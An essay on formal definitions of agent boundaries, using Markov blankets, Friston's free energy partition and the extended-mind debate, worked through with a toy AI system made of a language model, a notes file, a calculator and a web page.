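# Formal definitions of agent boundaries and the line between an AI system and its tools

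## What a line between an agent and its tools would have to do

An agent is a system that selects its outputs for their consequences. People are agents, and arguably so are bacteria and some computer programs. Several formal theories from statistics, causal modelling, reinforcement learning and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) try to define the boundary between such a system and its surroundings. Tools make this boundary hard to define. Here, a tool is anything an agent uses to perceive, remember, compute or act, whether or not it is part of the agent. The "self–tool line" is the boundary that puts some parts of a working system inside the agent and its tools outside.

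The physicist Niels Bohr illustrated the difficulty with a person holding a stick. When someone taps their way across a dark room, they feel the floor at the tip of the stick, so the stick belongs with the hand, on the side of the observer. If the same person stops and turns the stick over to look for cracks, it becomes one of the things observed, though the stick itself hasn't changed. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025), which argues that all agency is relative to choices of this kind, takes the example from a 1967 memoir of Bohr by his fellow physicist Oskar Klein. The paper adds that one could plausibly draw the boundary around the person with or without the stick.

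Some laboratory evidence supports the idea that people feel through what they hold. Earlier experiments found that people can tell where along a hand-held rod something touches it, and Longo (2026) reports that they can do so along more than one dimension of a held object. These findings are about perception and don't settle whether the rod is part of the person.

The example has a background in atomic physics, where the interaction between an object and the instrument that measures it is too large to ignore. Saunders, in *Complementarity and Scientific Rationality*, quotes Bohr's 1927 lecture at Como, where Bohr called the point at which observation enters the description "a question of convenience". *Between Myth and History* (2025) traces a similar idea through John von Neumann's 1932 treatise and David Bohm's 1951 book. Von Neumann treats grouping the instrument with the observer as equivalent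 to grouping it with the object. In Bohm's book, a camera can be grouped either with the things photographed or with the person who looks at the photograph.

Faye and Jaksland (2021) point out in *Barad, Bohr, and quantum mechanics* that Bohr took object and instrument to be separately real. They attribute the movable line between the two to Werner Heisenberg, who defended it against Bohr. This may seem to conflict with the Como lecture, perhaps partly because Bohr's emphasis changed. Saunders finds the later writings more concerned with the experimental arrangement than with an observer. In any case, the physics does not carry over to software, so the stick illustrates the question but is not evidence for an answer.

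### The example system

A small AI system can replace the example of the person with the stick. A language model M (a program that takes in text and produces text) keeps a notes file N, queries a calculator C and keeps the total on a web page W correct. N, C and W each exchange messages only with M, one in each direction. M writes a note to N and reads it back, sends a sum to C and receives the result, and sends an edit to W and receives the updated page. Real AI agents have more parts, and their builders divide them up in several ways.

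One might draw the boundary around M alone, since M does the selecting and the other three only respond to what it sends them. Philosophers have a general argument for drawing it this narrowly, which is that a close coupling between two things does not make one part of the other. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) traces this argument to Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa.

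The argument for drawing the line around both M and N comes from the position that Adams and Aizawa attacked. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined two people going to a museum. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers claimed that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. If every run of M starts blank, M is in Otto's position, since it relies on its notes for whatever it learned yesterday. But yesterday's total also survives on the web page, where M can read it, so anyone who counts N as part of the agent because it persists needs a further reason to exclude W.

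The widest plausible boundary includes M, N and C in the agent and leaves out only the web page, W, which they act on. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent as a compound software system that includes one or more models and acts within an environment. This boundary fits that definition only loosely, because the paper's specification of an example agent lists the computer's file system under the environment, which would put a notes file outside the agent with the web page.

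The choice affects what a safety test can show. A test of M alone will miss any mistake that M makes only after reading its own notes, and a test of M, N and C together may not show which of them caused a mistake.

### Graphs, bits and interventions

The formal theories share a few terms. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as the text of the note or the figure on the page. A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly influences. Because M both writes to N and reads from it, a graph with only four nodes would contain a loop. The usual remedy is to give each time step its own set of nodes, so that M at one step points to N at the next, and N points to M at the step after that.

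Leaving time aside, the example system is a star with M in the middle, and swapping the names of N, C and W doesn't change the picture. A definition that uses only the wiring therefore can't justify putting the notes inside and the page outside, because the same reasoning would equally justify the reverse. If it returns a single edge, N, C and W must be either all inside or all outside. Of the candidates above, only the edge around M alone meets that condition. To reach either of the others, a definition must use something besides the wiring: what the messages contain, how the parts respond when somebody interferes with them, or what the system is for.

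Conditional independence concerns what one variable reveals about another. Suppose M calculates the total and, in the same step, writes it both in the notes and on the page. Someone who sees only the note can tell what the page will show. But if they already know M's figure, reading the note adds no information about the page, as long as any errors in the two copies are unrelated. N and W are then conditionally independent given M.

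Mutual information puts a number on this. It measures, in bits, how much one variable reveals about another, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For the note and the page it is

I(N;W) = Σ p(n,w) log₂ [ p(n,w) / (p(n) p(w)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. Say the total is equally likely to be any of eight figures, and both copies are faithful. Each of the eight matching pairs then has probability 1/8, whereas unrelated copies would give it 1/64. The ratio is 8, and log₂ 8 = 3, so the note carries three bits about the page. Conditional mutual information is what remains once a third variable is known:

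I(N;W | M) = Σ p(n,w,m) log₂ [ p(n,w | m) / (p(n | m) p(w | m)) ].

Here the conditional mutual information between N and W given M is zero, which is equivalent to conditional independence. It would be one bit if, for example, the notes and the page were stored on a faulty disk that damaged both of them on half of all runs and neither on the rest. Someone who knew M's figure could then tell from the note whether the page had been damaged too. N and W would therefore have a connection that does not run through M.

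None of these quantities shows what causes what. Finding that out requires an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside and watching what else changes. In the step where M writes both copies, the note and the page normally share three bits, but if somebody overwrites the note by hand just afterwards, the page stays the same. If somebody changes M's figure before it writes, both copies change. One can also intervene on the rule a part follows, not just its present value. For instance, one could reprogram the calculator so that every sum comes out ten too high, then watch whether M begins to check its arithmetic some other way.

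### Four tests for a principled line

With this vocabulary almost anyone can write down a definition that draws some edge somewhere. Four requirements help to tell whether the edge deserves to be called principled:

1. The definition returns an edge. Given a description of the system, it picks out a set of parts, and nobody has to supply the answer by hand.
2. It returns only one.
3. The edge stays in the same place when somebody redescribes the same system.
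4. It separates the tools from the rest of the world, and not just the agent from everything else.

A definition has to return an edge at all, which is harder than it may sound. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) concluded that there was then no accepted formal way to identify entities, let alone agents, in multivariate Markov chains (systems of several variables in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one). Collisions are one source of trouble. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. Some methods identify a glider quite reliably at each moment, but when two gliders collide, these methods don't determine whether the resulting pattern is either of the original gliders.

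A toy definition shows how uniqueness and redescription interact. It defines the agent as the part linked to the most other parts. In the example system that is M, which has links to three parts, while N, C and W have links to one each. M can also be described in slightly more detail, as a reader that takes in the three incoming messages and a writer that sends the three outgoing ones, with a link between the two. The reader and the writer are then each linked to four parts, so the definition returns two agents instead of one, although the system has not changed.

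The requirement about tools is the most demanding, and it seems fair not to hold any particular theory of agents to it. But drawing an edge around something settles little. Biehl remarks that soap bubbles also hold together in the way his measure of an entity requires, and they are not agents. Similarly, an edge around M leaves the calculator outside along with every unrelated computer on the internet, and doesn't mark the calculator as M's tool. At the other extreme, a definition that makes the whole connected system the agent returns exactly one edge, which stays the same when M is split into a reader and a writer. This definition passes the easier tests, but it draws no line between the agent and its tools, since N, C and W all end up inside.

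### Three ways an edge can be relative

When a boundary moves because the same system is described differently, people tend to say that it "depends on the observer". That phrase covers at least three different situations, some more damaging to the proposed boundary than others.

An edge can be relative to the choice of variables. If someone models M and N as a single variable, "the assistant", no definition can place an edge between them. Abel and colleagues note that a causal test for agents by Zachary Kenton and colleagues depends on the choice of variables in this way, and that Kenton's group acknowledged it. Still, two people who apply the same definition to the same variables will get the same result, whatever they prefer. Speed is relative in a similar sense. A passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the platform, but speed is not a matter of opinion, because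 there is a rule for converting one figure into the other. In a 1938 address printed in *Atomic Physics and Human Knowledge*, Bohr distinguished this kind of relativity, where moving observers describe the same objects differently, from the atomic case, where the instrument interacts with the object. A theory would have to show whether a similar conversion rule exists for the edges of agents.

An edge can also be relative to a scale of time or space. During one reply that needs neither notes nor arithmetic, M works alone and N goes unused. Over a month of runs that each start blank, the work depends on N for continuity. In space, a programmer may see M and C as two separate services, while someone measuring the chip that runs both may see a single stretch of activity. A change of scale usually brings a change of variables, so the two kinds of relativity are easy to confuse. Both differ from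 an edge that actually moves. *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the distinction between an agent's actions and its observations can shift as its control and understanding grow. That would be a change in the agent, and everyone could agree on when it happened.

Finally, an edge can be relative to an observer's purposes. Two people may agree on the variables, the scale and every measurement, and still draw different lines. An auditor who wants to know what changed the total on the page will treat M, N and C as one thing, while an engineer looking for a wrong sum has to keep C apart from M, and neither is mistaken. Abel and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed judging talk of a system's goals by how useful it is for explaining the system. Some lines still serve a given purpose better than others, since an engineer who treats the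 calculator as part of the model will have a harder time finding the fault.

Bohr's stick only looks like a case of this last kind. Someone's purpose does change between tapping with the stick and inspecting it, but that purpose is the holder's, and a disinterested onlooker could tell by watching which one the holder was doing.

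## Markov blankets and how many of them one system has

The most direct way to turn conditional independence into a boundary is the Markov blanket. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 for a single variable X in a larger network. A set of other variables B is a Markov blanket of X if someone who knows the values in B can learn nothing more about X from the rest of the network. With ⊥ for "is independent of", that is

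X ⊥ everything else | B.

In a causal graph without loops, the Markov blanket of a variable X consists of X's parents (the variables with an arrow into X), its children (the variables that X has an arrow into) and the other parents of those children. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with seven nodes. Node 5 has parents 2 and 3 and children 6 and 7, and node 4 is another parent of one of the children, so the blanket of node 5 is {2, 3, 4, 6, 7}. Once the values of those five nodes are known, the only remaining node, node 1, provides no further information about node 5.

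The other parents belong in the blanket because, once the shared child is known, they can provide information about X even though they have no influence on it. Suppose the web page shows a wrong total, and the only possible causes are a mistake by M and an edit by a passing visitor. Finding out that the visitor changed the figure makes it less likely that M made a mistake. So once the page is in M's blanket, the visitor has to be in it too.

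### When the smallest blanket is unique

A Markov blanket can contain unnecessary nodes. If we add node 1 to the five-node blanket of node 5, the six nodes are still a blanket. Pearl called a blanket a Markov boundary if no smaller part of it is also a blanket.

A variable can have more than one Markov boundary. Suppose the only variables are M's figure, the note (N) and the page (W), and both copies are always faithful. Either copy alone then reveals M's figure, so {N} and {W} are both Markov boundaries of M. This can happen because some combinations of values never occur, such as a note that reads 5 beside a page that reads 7. If every combination has a probability above zero, the Markov boundary is unique. The overlap of any two blankets of X is then also a blanket of X, so two different Markov boundaries would share a smaller blanket, but a Markov boundary by definition contains no smaller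 blanket. In the example, if each copy has a small independent chance of every possible error, the only Markov boundary is {N, W}, because the second copy helps to check the first.

This uniqueness holds only for a given list of variables. If the list leaves out the note, M's boundary is {W}, and if the list includes it, the boundary is {N, W}, although nothing about M has changed. Somebody also has to choose which variable or group of variables the blanket surrounds. Facchin notes in *Extended predictive minds* that nobody can point to a graph and simply ask where the Markov blanket is.

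### Friston's partition

The neuroscientist Karl Friston used blankets for a more ambitious purpose, to mark off whole organisms. His free energy principle is a theory of how things persist. It holds that an organism stays in existence by keeping its long-run surprise low, where surprise measures how improbable its sensory input is, given the kind of organism it is. The theory needs a line between the organism and the rest of the world, and Friston drew it by sorting all the states of a system into four groups:

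- External states (η) belong to the surroundings.
- Sensory states (s) influence the internal states, which do not directly influence them.
- Internal states (μ) lie behind the blanket.
- Active states (a) influence the external states, which do not directly influence them.

The sensory and active states together form the blanket. Given their values, the inside and the outside are independent:

p(μ, η | s, a) = p(μ | s, a) p(η | s, a).

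The usual example is a cell, with the membrane as the blanket between the cell's contents and the fluid around it. Here too, somebody has to choose what counts as inside first. In a simulation that Friston published in 2013, particles interacted in a "primordial soup". According to Facchin, Friston then took the eight most densely coupled particles as the internal states and worked out their blanket. A different rule for choosing the particles could have given a different blanket.

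### The example system over time

In the example system, the messages are the natural candidates for the blanket. Those M sends to its tools serve as the active states, and those it receives serve as the sensory states. Checking whether the independence holds requires unrolling the loops into time steps.

Let m(t) be the state of M at step t, and let xᵢ(t) be the state of tool i, where i stands for N, C or W. M sends aᵢ(t) to tool i and receives sᵢ(t) from it, and both messages affect the next step. Without a subscript, a(t) and s(t) stand for all three messages at once. If the four parts start out independent of one another, the probability of a whole run is

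p(run) = p(m(0)) ∏ₜ p(a(t) | m(t)) p(m(t+1) | m(t), a(t), s(t))
 × ∏ᵢ { p(xᵢ(0)) ∏ₜ p(sᵢ(t) | xᵢ(t)) p(xᵢ(t+1) | xᵢ(t), aᵢ(t)) }.

The first line describes M and the second describes the tools, with one bracket for each. Now fix every message from the first step to the last. The first line then contains nothing unknown except M's states, and each bracket contains nothing unknown except the states of one tool. When a probability splits into separate factors like this, the parts are independent. So, with letters that now stand for whole histories,

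p(m, w | a, s) = p(m | a, s) p(w | a, s).

If M and W start out independent, someone who has read the full message log learns nothing more about the page by looking inside M. This would not hold if M's training data included an old copy of the page, because M would then contain information about W that no message in the log accounts for.

*Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) proves a general result of this kind. The result requires the next states of the two sides to be independent of each other, given everything that has happened so far.

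Friston's condition, as researchers have usually applied it, is stricter because it conditions only on the blanket's present states. The example system generally fails it. Suppose that in the first step M sends W a total, equally likely to be any of eight figures, which M then keeps in memory and the page displays. By the fifth step the current messages are all blank and carry no information about the total, but M's memory and the page still share three bits because both hold the total from the first message. Conditioning on that message as well reduces the shared information to zero.

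Rosas and colleagues credit Nathaniel Virgo with first noticing this problem. They show that if present messages were enough, M could share no more information with its surroundings than it shares with those messages. In the fifth step, that would be zero bits instead of three. The stricter condition thus rules out something as ordinary as an old memory that is not in use. Some more recent work in Friston's tradition avoids this problem. For example, *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, 2024) defines the blanket over whole paths through time, which matches the calculation above. Under this definition, the boundary can no longer be found at a single moment, as a cell membrane can, and is closer to a complete record of the messages exchanged.

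### Four blankets for one system

The same calculation also works if N is inside. We combine N's bracket from the second line with the line for M. The messages between M and N now pass between two internal parts, so they no longer belong to the blanket and need not be fixed. The remaining messages still separate M and N from C and W, because no factor contains both an internal state and an external one. C can be moved inside in the same way, with or without N.

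Each tool that connects only to M can therefore go inside or stay outside, independently of the others. If there are k such tools besides W, there are 2ᵏ valid blankets that contain M and leave W outside. Here k is two, which gives four:

| Inside | Messages that form the blanket | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| M | to and from N, C and W | N, C, W |
| M and N | to and from C and W | C, W |
| M and C | to and from N and W | N, W |
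| M, N and C | to and from W | W |

An assistant with ten such tools besides the page would have 1,024 Markov blankets. Leaving the page, W, outside the boundary is also a stipulation, because W enters the equation in the same way as any other tool. A boundary that included M and W but left out the notes would pass the same test.

This is consistent with the uniqueness result, which concerns the smallest blanket around a given inside. Each blanket in the table is the smallest one for its own inside, as long as every message carries some information that the others lack. (A calculator that never errs would be an exception, because its replies follow from the questions and the blanket could omit them.) However, the Markov blanket doesn't meet the requirement that a definition of the agent's edge return only one edge.

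The "causal blanket" of Rosas and colleagues, a more refined definition, has the same difficulty. It is the minimum information about each side's past needed to predict the other side's next step. They prove that any split of a process into two sides has exactly one causal blanket, apart from relabelling, but someone has to supply the split. They propose comparing splits by measuring how much information the two sides' next states share beyond what the joint past explains. In the example system, that figure is zero for all four lines.

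The score isn't always zero. Suppose N and W share the faulty disk from the earlier example, and at every step the disk damages both files or neither. Any line between N and W then leaves one bit per step unexplained, so the two lines that put the notes inside and the page outside don't score zero. The other two, around M alone and around M and C, still do. Facts about the hardware can therefore rule out some candidates, but here two remain.

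Having a blanket also doesn't show that a system is an agent. The messages between M and the calculator form a blanket around the calculator by itself. Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that the formalism covers coupled pendulums, which few people would call autonomous. They add that an autonomous system must also be able to adjust how it is coupled to its environment.

### The argument over Otto's notebook

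Philosophers ran into this surplus of blankets when they used Markov blankets to settle an older dispute about whether a mind can extend beyond the head. Clark and Chalmers had argued in 1998 that it can, relying on what they called the parity principle: a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if people would readily call it that had it happened inside the head.

Gertler divides the argument into two components. One concerns processing, and implies that a calculator that someone always carries and consistently uses may be part of their cognitive system. The other, which she finds more contentious, concerns beliefs and includes the case of Otto's notebook. Clark explains in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that the claim was only ever about standing beliefs, such as the belief that Missouri is a US state, which people hold without constantly rehearsing them.

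The two components correspond to C and N in the example system. Parity supports a line around M and N, since the notes serve M as the notebook serves Otto, and perhaps one around C as well. But the comparison with Otto is imperfect. Everyone agrees that what goes on in Otto's head counts as his thinking, so the notebook can be compared with that. M has no equally clear inside. Its inside could be only the numbers fixed by training, or those numbers together with the text M is currently processing. The notes seem less external if that text is included.

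### Hohwy's case for staying inside the head

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy used Markov blankets to argue that the notebook is outside the agent. *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* (Hohwy, 2017) starts from the free energy principle, according to which an organism persists by making its sensory input predictable, either by revising its model of the world or by acting until its predictions come true. Hohwy identifies the agent with this model, and the model with the internal states behind a blanket. Those states have access only to the blanket, so the agent has to infer everything beyond it and couldn't tell apart two causes that produced the same input. Hohwy accepts that such an agent can never rule out Descartes's evil demon, who feeds it false sensations.

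In "The Self-Evidencing Brain" (2016), Jakob Hohwy argues that the mind begins at the sensory receptors and ends mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain's predictions about the position of the body arrive. On his view, anything further out, including a notebook, is a hidden cause that the brain has to infer.

Hohwy knew that an organism has many blankets, and he proposed ranking them by how well the agent each one bounds keeps returning to a limited set of states over the long run. The agent that does this best is the one that matters. He thought this was most plausibly the nervous system because, in words Facchin quotes, "extended agents do not maintain low entropy in the long run". He also objected to counting the notebook because it would give one organism two overlapping boundaries, and therefore two agents. By that reasoning, the example system contains at least four agents, and M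 is part of all of them.

### Clark's reply

Clark answers that Markov blankets pick out "neither a unique nor a stationary boundary", and that supporters of the extended mind never needed to abolish boundaries. They need only the claim that there are several, and that which one matters depends on what someone wants to explain. (Clark also argues that blankets move over an agent's life.)

Hohwy had doubted that notebooks play any part in minimising prediction error. Clark replies that a part can serve the system's purpose without doing what the whole system does. For example, some birds swallow stones that grind up food in the gizzard, and these stones help to keep the bird alive even though they are inert. He also imagines aliens whose brains store some memories as fixed images, which they have to reinterpret at each retrieval. Nobody would deny that these images were part of the aliens'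 minds, and Clark sees no principled reason to treat a notebook differently just because it is outside the skin. If he is right, storing only text is no reason to exclude the notes file from the agent.

Clark compares the notebook to spectacles or a blind person's cane. While the cane is in use, it marks a limit of the evidence available to the brain. If its owner loses it, it becomes one more object to find. Clark concludes that we should not identify a lasting agent with any fixed boundary, so two overlapping boundaries don't have to mean two agents.

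This seems to me a good answer to Hohwy's objections, but it does not help us choose among the four lines in the table. M and N together can form one defensible unit even if M alone is also a defensible unit.

### Nested boundaries, and what selects one

Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019), in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, accept that boundaries are nested and exist at several scales, and that some include objects in the environment. They develop the idea in *The Markov Blanketed Mind*, a summary of their book. They place a blanket around a spider and its web because the two work together to catch prey. They also place one around Otto and his notebook, because without the notebook he would keep running into surprises.

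In the example system, the boundary around M and N overlaps the boundary around M and C, but neither contains the other. Both enclose two parts, so choosing a scale would not decide between them, as it could if the boundaries were nested.

Kirchhoff and Kiverstein count an outside resource as part of the mind if it is poised to help keep surprise low over time. Facchin observes that this is essentially Hohwy's criterion, although Hohwy drew the opposite conclusion from it. Facchin also thinks the criterion lets in too much. Clothes and the liver both help keep body temperature within its expected range, yet neither is part of anyone's thinking. The criterion can also let in too little. If surgeons remove part of a child's brain, that part contributes nothing for most of her life, but it was surely part of her thinking before the operation. Facchin himself believes that minds extend, so he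 is not objecting to Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's conclusion.

In the example system, this criterion makes a good case for counting N as part of the agent, since M would often go wrong without its notes. But there is a similar case for counting the fan that cools the server. Excluding the fan would require adding a condition that the parts of an agent must do something with information, and that condition would then determine the boundary.

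The remaining option is to choose a boundary according to what one wants to explain, as Clark recommends. Engineers can work this way without much difficulty. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024), a theoretical paper, sets out several ways to model a person using a computer, none of which requires a view on where the user's mind ends. To test a design, one can treat a simulated user as the agent and the computer as part of its environment. To build an adaptive system, one can treat the computer, or an interface between the computer and the user, as the agent.

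All four lines in the table hold whatever anyone wants to explain, so choosing a blanket by interest doesn't make the independence facts subjective. One could say that all the blankets exist and people select among them, but this assumes that blankets are features of the world and not only of models, which is disputed. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues write that blankets have only "supposedly" resolved debates about the boundaries of the mind.

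Facchin argues that even if every blanket is real, researchers' interests should not decide which one bounds the agent. A scientist who studies only the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, has not shown that the mind is the hippocampus. Similarly, an engineer who finds it convenient to debug M and N together has not shown that the notes are part of the agent.

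## Whether a Markov blanket belongs to the world or to the model

The choice among the example system's four blankets matters only if the system really has them. They came from an equation, which came from a graph that somebody drew. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue that much of the literature on the free energy principle confuses features of such graphs with features of the things they describe. The journal published 35 commentaries with the article, and some defend blankets as a guide to where an agent ends.

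### From the graph to the organism

Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate Pearl's original use of Markov blankets with a burglar alarm. A neighbour, John, phones the owner when he hears the alarm, but his tinnitus sometimes makes him phone when it is silent. The blanket of John's call consists of the states of the alarm and his tinnitus, which do not form a physical boundary around the call. Bruineberg and colleagues call this a "Pearl blanket" and compare it to the contour lines on a map, which help a walker but are not on the hillside.

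"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" uses "Pearl blanket" for a blanket that belongs to a model and "Friston blanket" for one that is supposed to be part of the world, like a mountain or a river. Its evidence that researchers move from the first sense to the second comes mostly from what those researchers have written. In a 2018 paper, Micah Allen and Friston first wrote that a system's boundary can be described as a Markov blanket, which is a claim about description. On the next page they wrote that the system's very existence depends on conserving this boundary, which is a claim about what keeps an organism alive.

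They mainly argue that the mathematics doesn't justify this step. Friston chose the eight internal particles in his simulated primordial soup before looking for their blanket, and he made other choices too. The particles affected each other through both Newtonian and electrochemical forces, but he counted only the electrochemical ones as links in the graph. A different threshold for counting a link would have produced a different graph. He also assumed that the soup had reached a steady state by the end of the simulation. All the forces were short-range, so the particles that interacted with the inner eight had to lie close to them, which helps explain why the blanket looks like a cell membrane on screen.

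Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that using Markov blankets to draw the boundaries of agents leads to a dilemma. As a statistical tool, a blanket is uncontroversial but doesn't determine where an agent ends. As a real boundary, it needs further premises about how the graph corresponds to the world, and the substance of the claim may come entirely from those premises. Blankets may still be real boundaries, but the equations can't show that they are, so anyone who believes this needs a separate argument.

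### The doctor's hammer

The article's main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's intention leads to a hammer blow, and a patient's intention leads to a motor command from the brain. Either the blow or the command can activate neurons in the spinal cord, which make the leg move. Somebody else could also move the leg by kicking it.

Bruineberg and colleagues work out the Markov blanket for two choices of what is inside it. The last row of the table adds that the hammer acts on the neurons only by stretching a tendon, a detail they discuss but don't draw.

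| Inside | Blanket |
|---|---|
| Motor command | patient's intention, spinal neurons, hammer |
| Spinal neurons | motor command, hammer, movement, other person's kick |
| Motor command, with the tendon added to the graph | patient's intention, spinal neurons, tendon |

A different choice of internal variables naturally gives a different blanket. The labels on the blanket's variables can also mislead. In a preprint of the article, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues apply Friston's scheme to a network of twenty variables, and the variables labelled "sensory" are not the ones that serve as observations in the network.

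The hammer is a more serious problem. It belongs to the blanket of the motor command because it is another parent of the spinal neurons, so under Friston's scheme it counts as one of the patient's sensory states. Few people would accept a doctor's hammer as part of a patient's sensory surface. Leaving out such co-parents would avoid this, but the set would no longer guarantee conditional independence, which was the reason for using blankets.

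Adding the tendon replaces the hammer in the blanket with part of the patient's body. This apparent improvement comes from redrawing the graph. More causes can be added in the same way, since there is always one closer to the neurons than the last one listed. Bruineberg and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Anderson, who sees no way to stop before the chemicals at the nearest synapse.

The example system has the same problem. If the graph has an arrow straight from M to the web page, a visitor who edits the page belongs to M's blanket, just as the hammer belongs to the patient's. If the graph has a separate variable for the edit that M sends, only M influences that variable, and the visitor stays outside the blanket. The second graph is surely better for most purposes, but both describe the same system, so the blanket fails the requirement that a boundary stay in place when somebody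 redescribes the system.

Data alone don't determine which graph is right. The standard statistical method for choosing between graphs, Bayesian model selection, rewards a model for predicting the data accurately and penalises it for complexity, so the result depends on which data were collected. A brain scan that averages over thousands of neurons can't support a graph with one node per neuron, even though the neurons are real. The result also depends on the question, because a model that can predict whether a house is being burgled may be no use for explaining how the alarm works.

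### One construct or two

Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, argues that Pearl blankets and Friston blankets are the same kind of blanket. On this view, a Pearl blanket is a Markov blanket in a static network, and a Friston blanket is a Markov blanket in a system that changes over time. Ramstead compares this with the number 1, which is the same number among the natural numbers, where nothing lies between 1 and 2, and among the real numbers, where infinitely many numbers do.

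The analogy seems right mathematically. The calculation for the example system used Pearl's notion of independence throughout, and unrolling the system in time didn't require a new one. But the analogy doesn't answer the objection about maps and territories, because a model of a changing system is still a model.

Ramstead answers that objection by embracing instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are useful fictions and not literally true. The free energy principle is then a branch of physics that doesn't require Markov blankets to be real. Bruineberg and colleagues had distinguished "inference with a model", where a scientist or an organism uses a model to draw conclusions, from "inference within a model", where one part of the model draws conclusions about another. Ramstead argues that an instrumentalist has no robust philosophical difference to draw between the two, since in both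 cases a scientist is describing something as if it made inferences.

This is hard to reconcile with a 2019 paper by Ramstead and others, which Bruineberg and colleagues quote: "The claims we are making about the boundaries of cognitive systems are ontological." Ramstead says that Bruineberg and colleagues misunderstood the project, which was always to build scientific models of boundaries and test them against evidence. Whichever reading of the 2019 paper is correct, the instrumentalist position can't support Hohwy's argument, because if a blanket around the brain is a useful fiction, it can't show that Otto's notebook really lies outside his mind.

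Instrumentalism still allows some blankets to be better supported than others. Suppose the notes and the page are both stored on the faulty disk. A model that leaves out the disk will predict that the two files fail independently, and enough records of damaged files would count against that model. An instrumentalist can therefore reject its blanket without claiming that any blanket exists outside models.

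Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, think the choice between treating a blanket as a modelling tool and treating it as real is too stark. A researcher can start by using a blanket for convenience, then add details about the mechanism, such as how a cell produces its own membrane. As the details accumulate, the model's causal claims become more specific and the researcher moves gradually towards realism.

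Seth and colleagues apply the same idea to the difference between being a model and having one. The Watt governor is a mechanical device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. An observer can describe it as making inferences about the engine, but in their view it is at most a model of its surroundings and doesn't have one. They suggest that saying a system has a model is justified if it leads to new testable predictions.

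This is probably close to how scientists work in practice. But in the cell example, the account of how the membrane forms, rather than the blanket, makes the boundary more credible, and Bruineberg and colleagues could say that this supports their case. Seth and colleagues answer that the blanket is still useful because it specifies which parts of the model concern the boundary, though this is a more modest role than finding the boundary.

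*Bayesian realism and structural representation* (2022) defends realism outright. It rejects the charge that realists mistake an abstraction for a thing, and appeals to structural realism, the view that a good theory can get the relations between things right even if it is wrong about what the things are. A structural realist could say that the independence between M and the page, given the messages, is a real relation, whether the messages are text or voltages.

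It is hard for any realist to say why one mapping between graph and world is privileged. Hohwy and others appeal to the free energy principle and count only the blankets of systems that minimise free energy. Bruineberg and colleagues object that this excludes very little. Researchers have described the Watt governor, the Earth's climate and networks of enzymes in these terms. If the criterion admits the Watt governor, which is a steam-engine part, it is unlikely to exclude a calculator. Menary and Gillett (2022), in *Markov blankets do not demarcate the boundaries of the mind*, go further than Bruineberg and colleagues and argue that neither kind of blanket can settle the dispute over the extended mind.

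### When the wiring and the statistics disagree

Researchers also disagree about the technical definition of a blanket in a changing system. In the soup simulation, Friston identified the blanket by tracing which particles directly affect which others. Elsewhere the blanket is defined by a statistical condition, that the inside and the outside are independent given the blanket's present state. In an ordinary graph without loops, the pattern of direct effects guarantees this independence. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) points out that different papers on the principle use definitions that are not equivalent.

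A small calculation, not taken from their paper, shows how the two can come apart. Let w be the figure on the page, s the message that M receives and m the figure in M's memory, each measured from its average. The message drifts towards the page and the memory drifts towards the message, while random noise disturbs all three. With a prime for the rate of change,

w′ = −w + noise
s′ = w − s + noise
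m′ = s − m + noise.

Nothing connects w and m directly. If the three noise terms are independent and equally strong, and the system has settled down, then w and m are independent given the present s exactly when

cov(w, m) − cov(w, s) cov(s, m) / var(s) = 0,

where cov measures how far two quantities vary together and var how much one quantity varies. In suitable units, cov(w, m) is 1/4, cov(w, s) is 1/2, cov(s, m) is 7/8 and var(s) is 3/2. The left-hand side is then 1/4 − 7/24 = −1/24, so the independence fails. The reason is that the memory lags behind the message. If m is unusually high for the present s, the message was probably higher a moment ago and has been falling, which suggests that the figure on the page is low.

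Now suppose that every influence is mutual and equally strong in both directions:

w′ = s − 2w + noise
s′ = w + m − 2s + noise
m′ = s − 2m + noise.

Here cov(w, m) is again 1/4, but cov(w, s) and cov(s, m) are both 1/2 and var(s) is 1. The left-hand side is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, so the present message is an exact blanket. But in this model the message affects the page as strongly as the page affects the message, which is an odd way to model reading a web page.

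The opposite mismatch is also possible. If w′ = m − w + noise and m′ = −w − m + noise, the page and the memory influence each other directly, with no message between them. But m raises w exactly as strongly as w lowers m, so the two effects cancel and the present values are independent. Someone who looked only at those values would find a boundary between the page and the memory, even though each directly affects the other.

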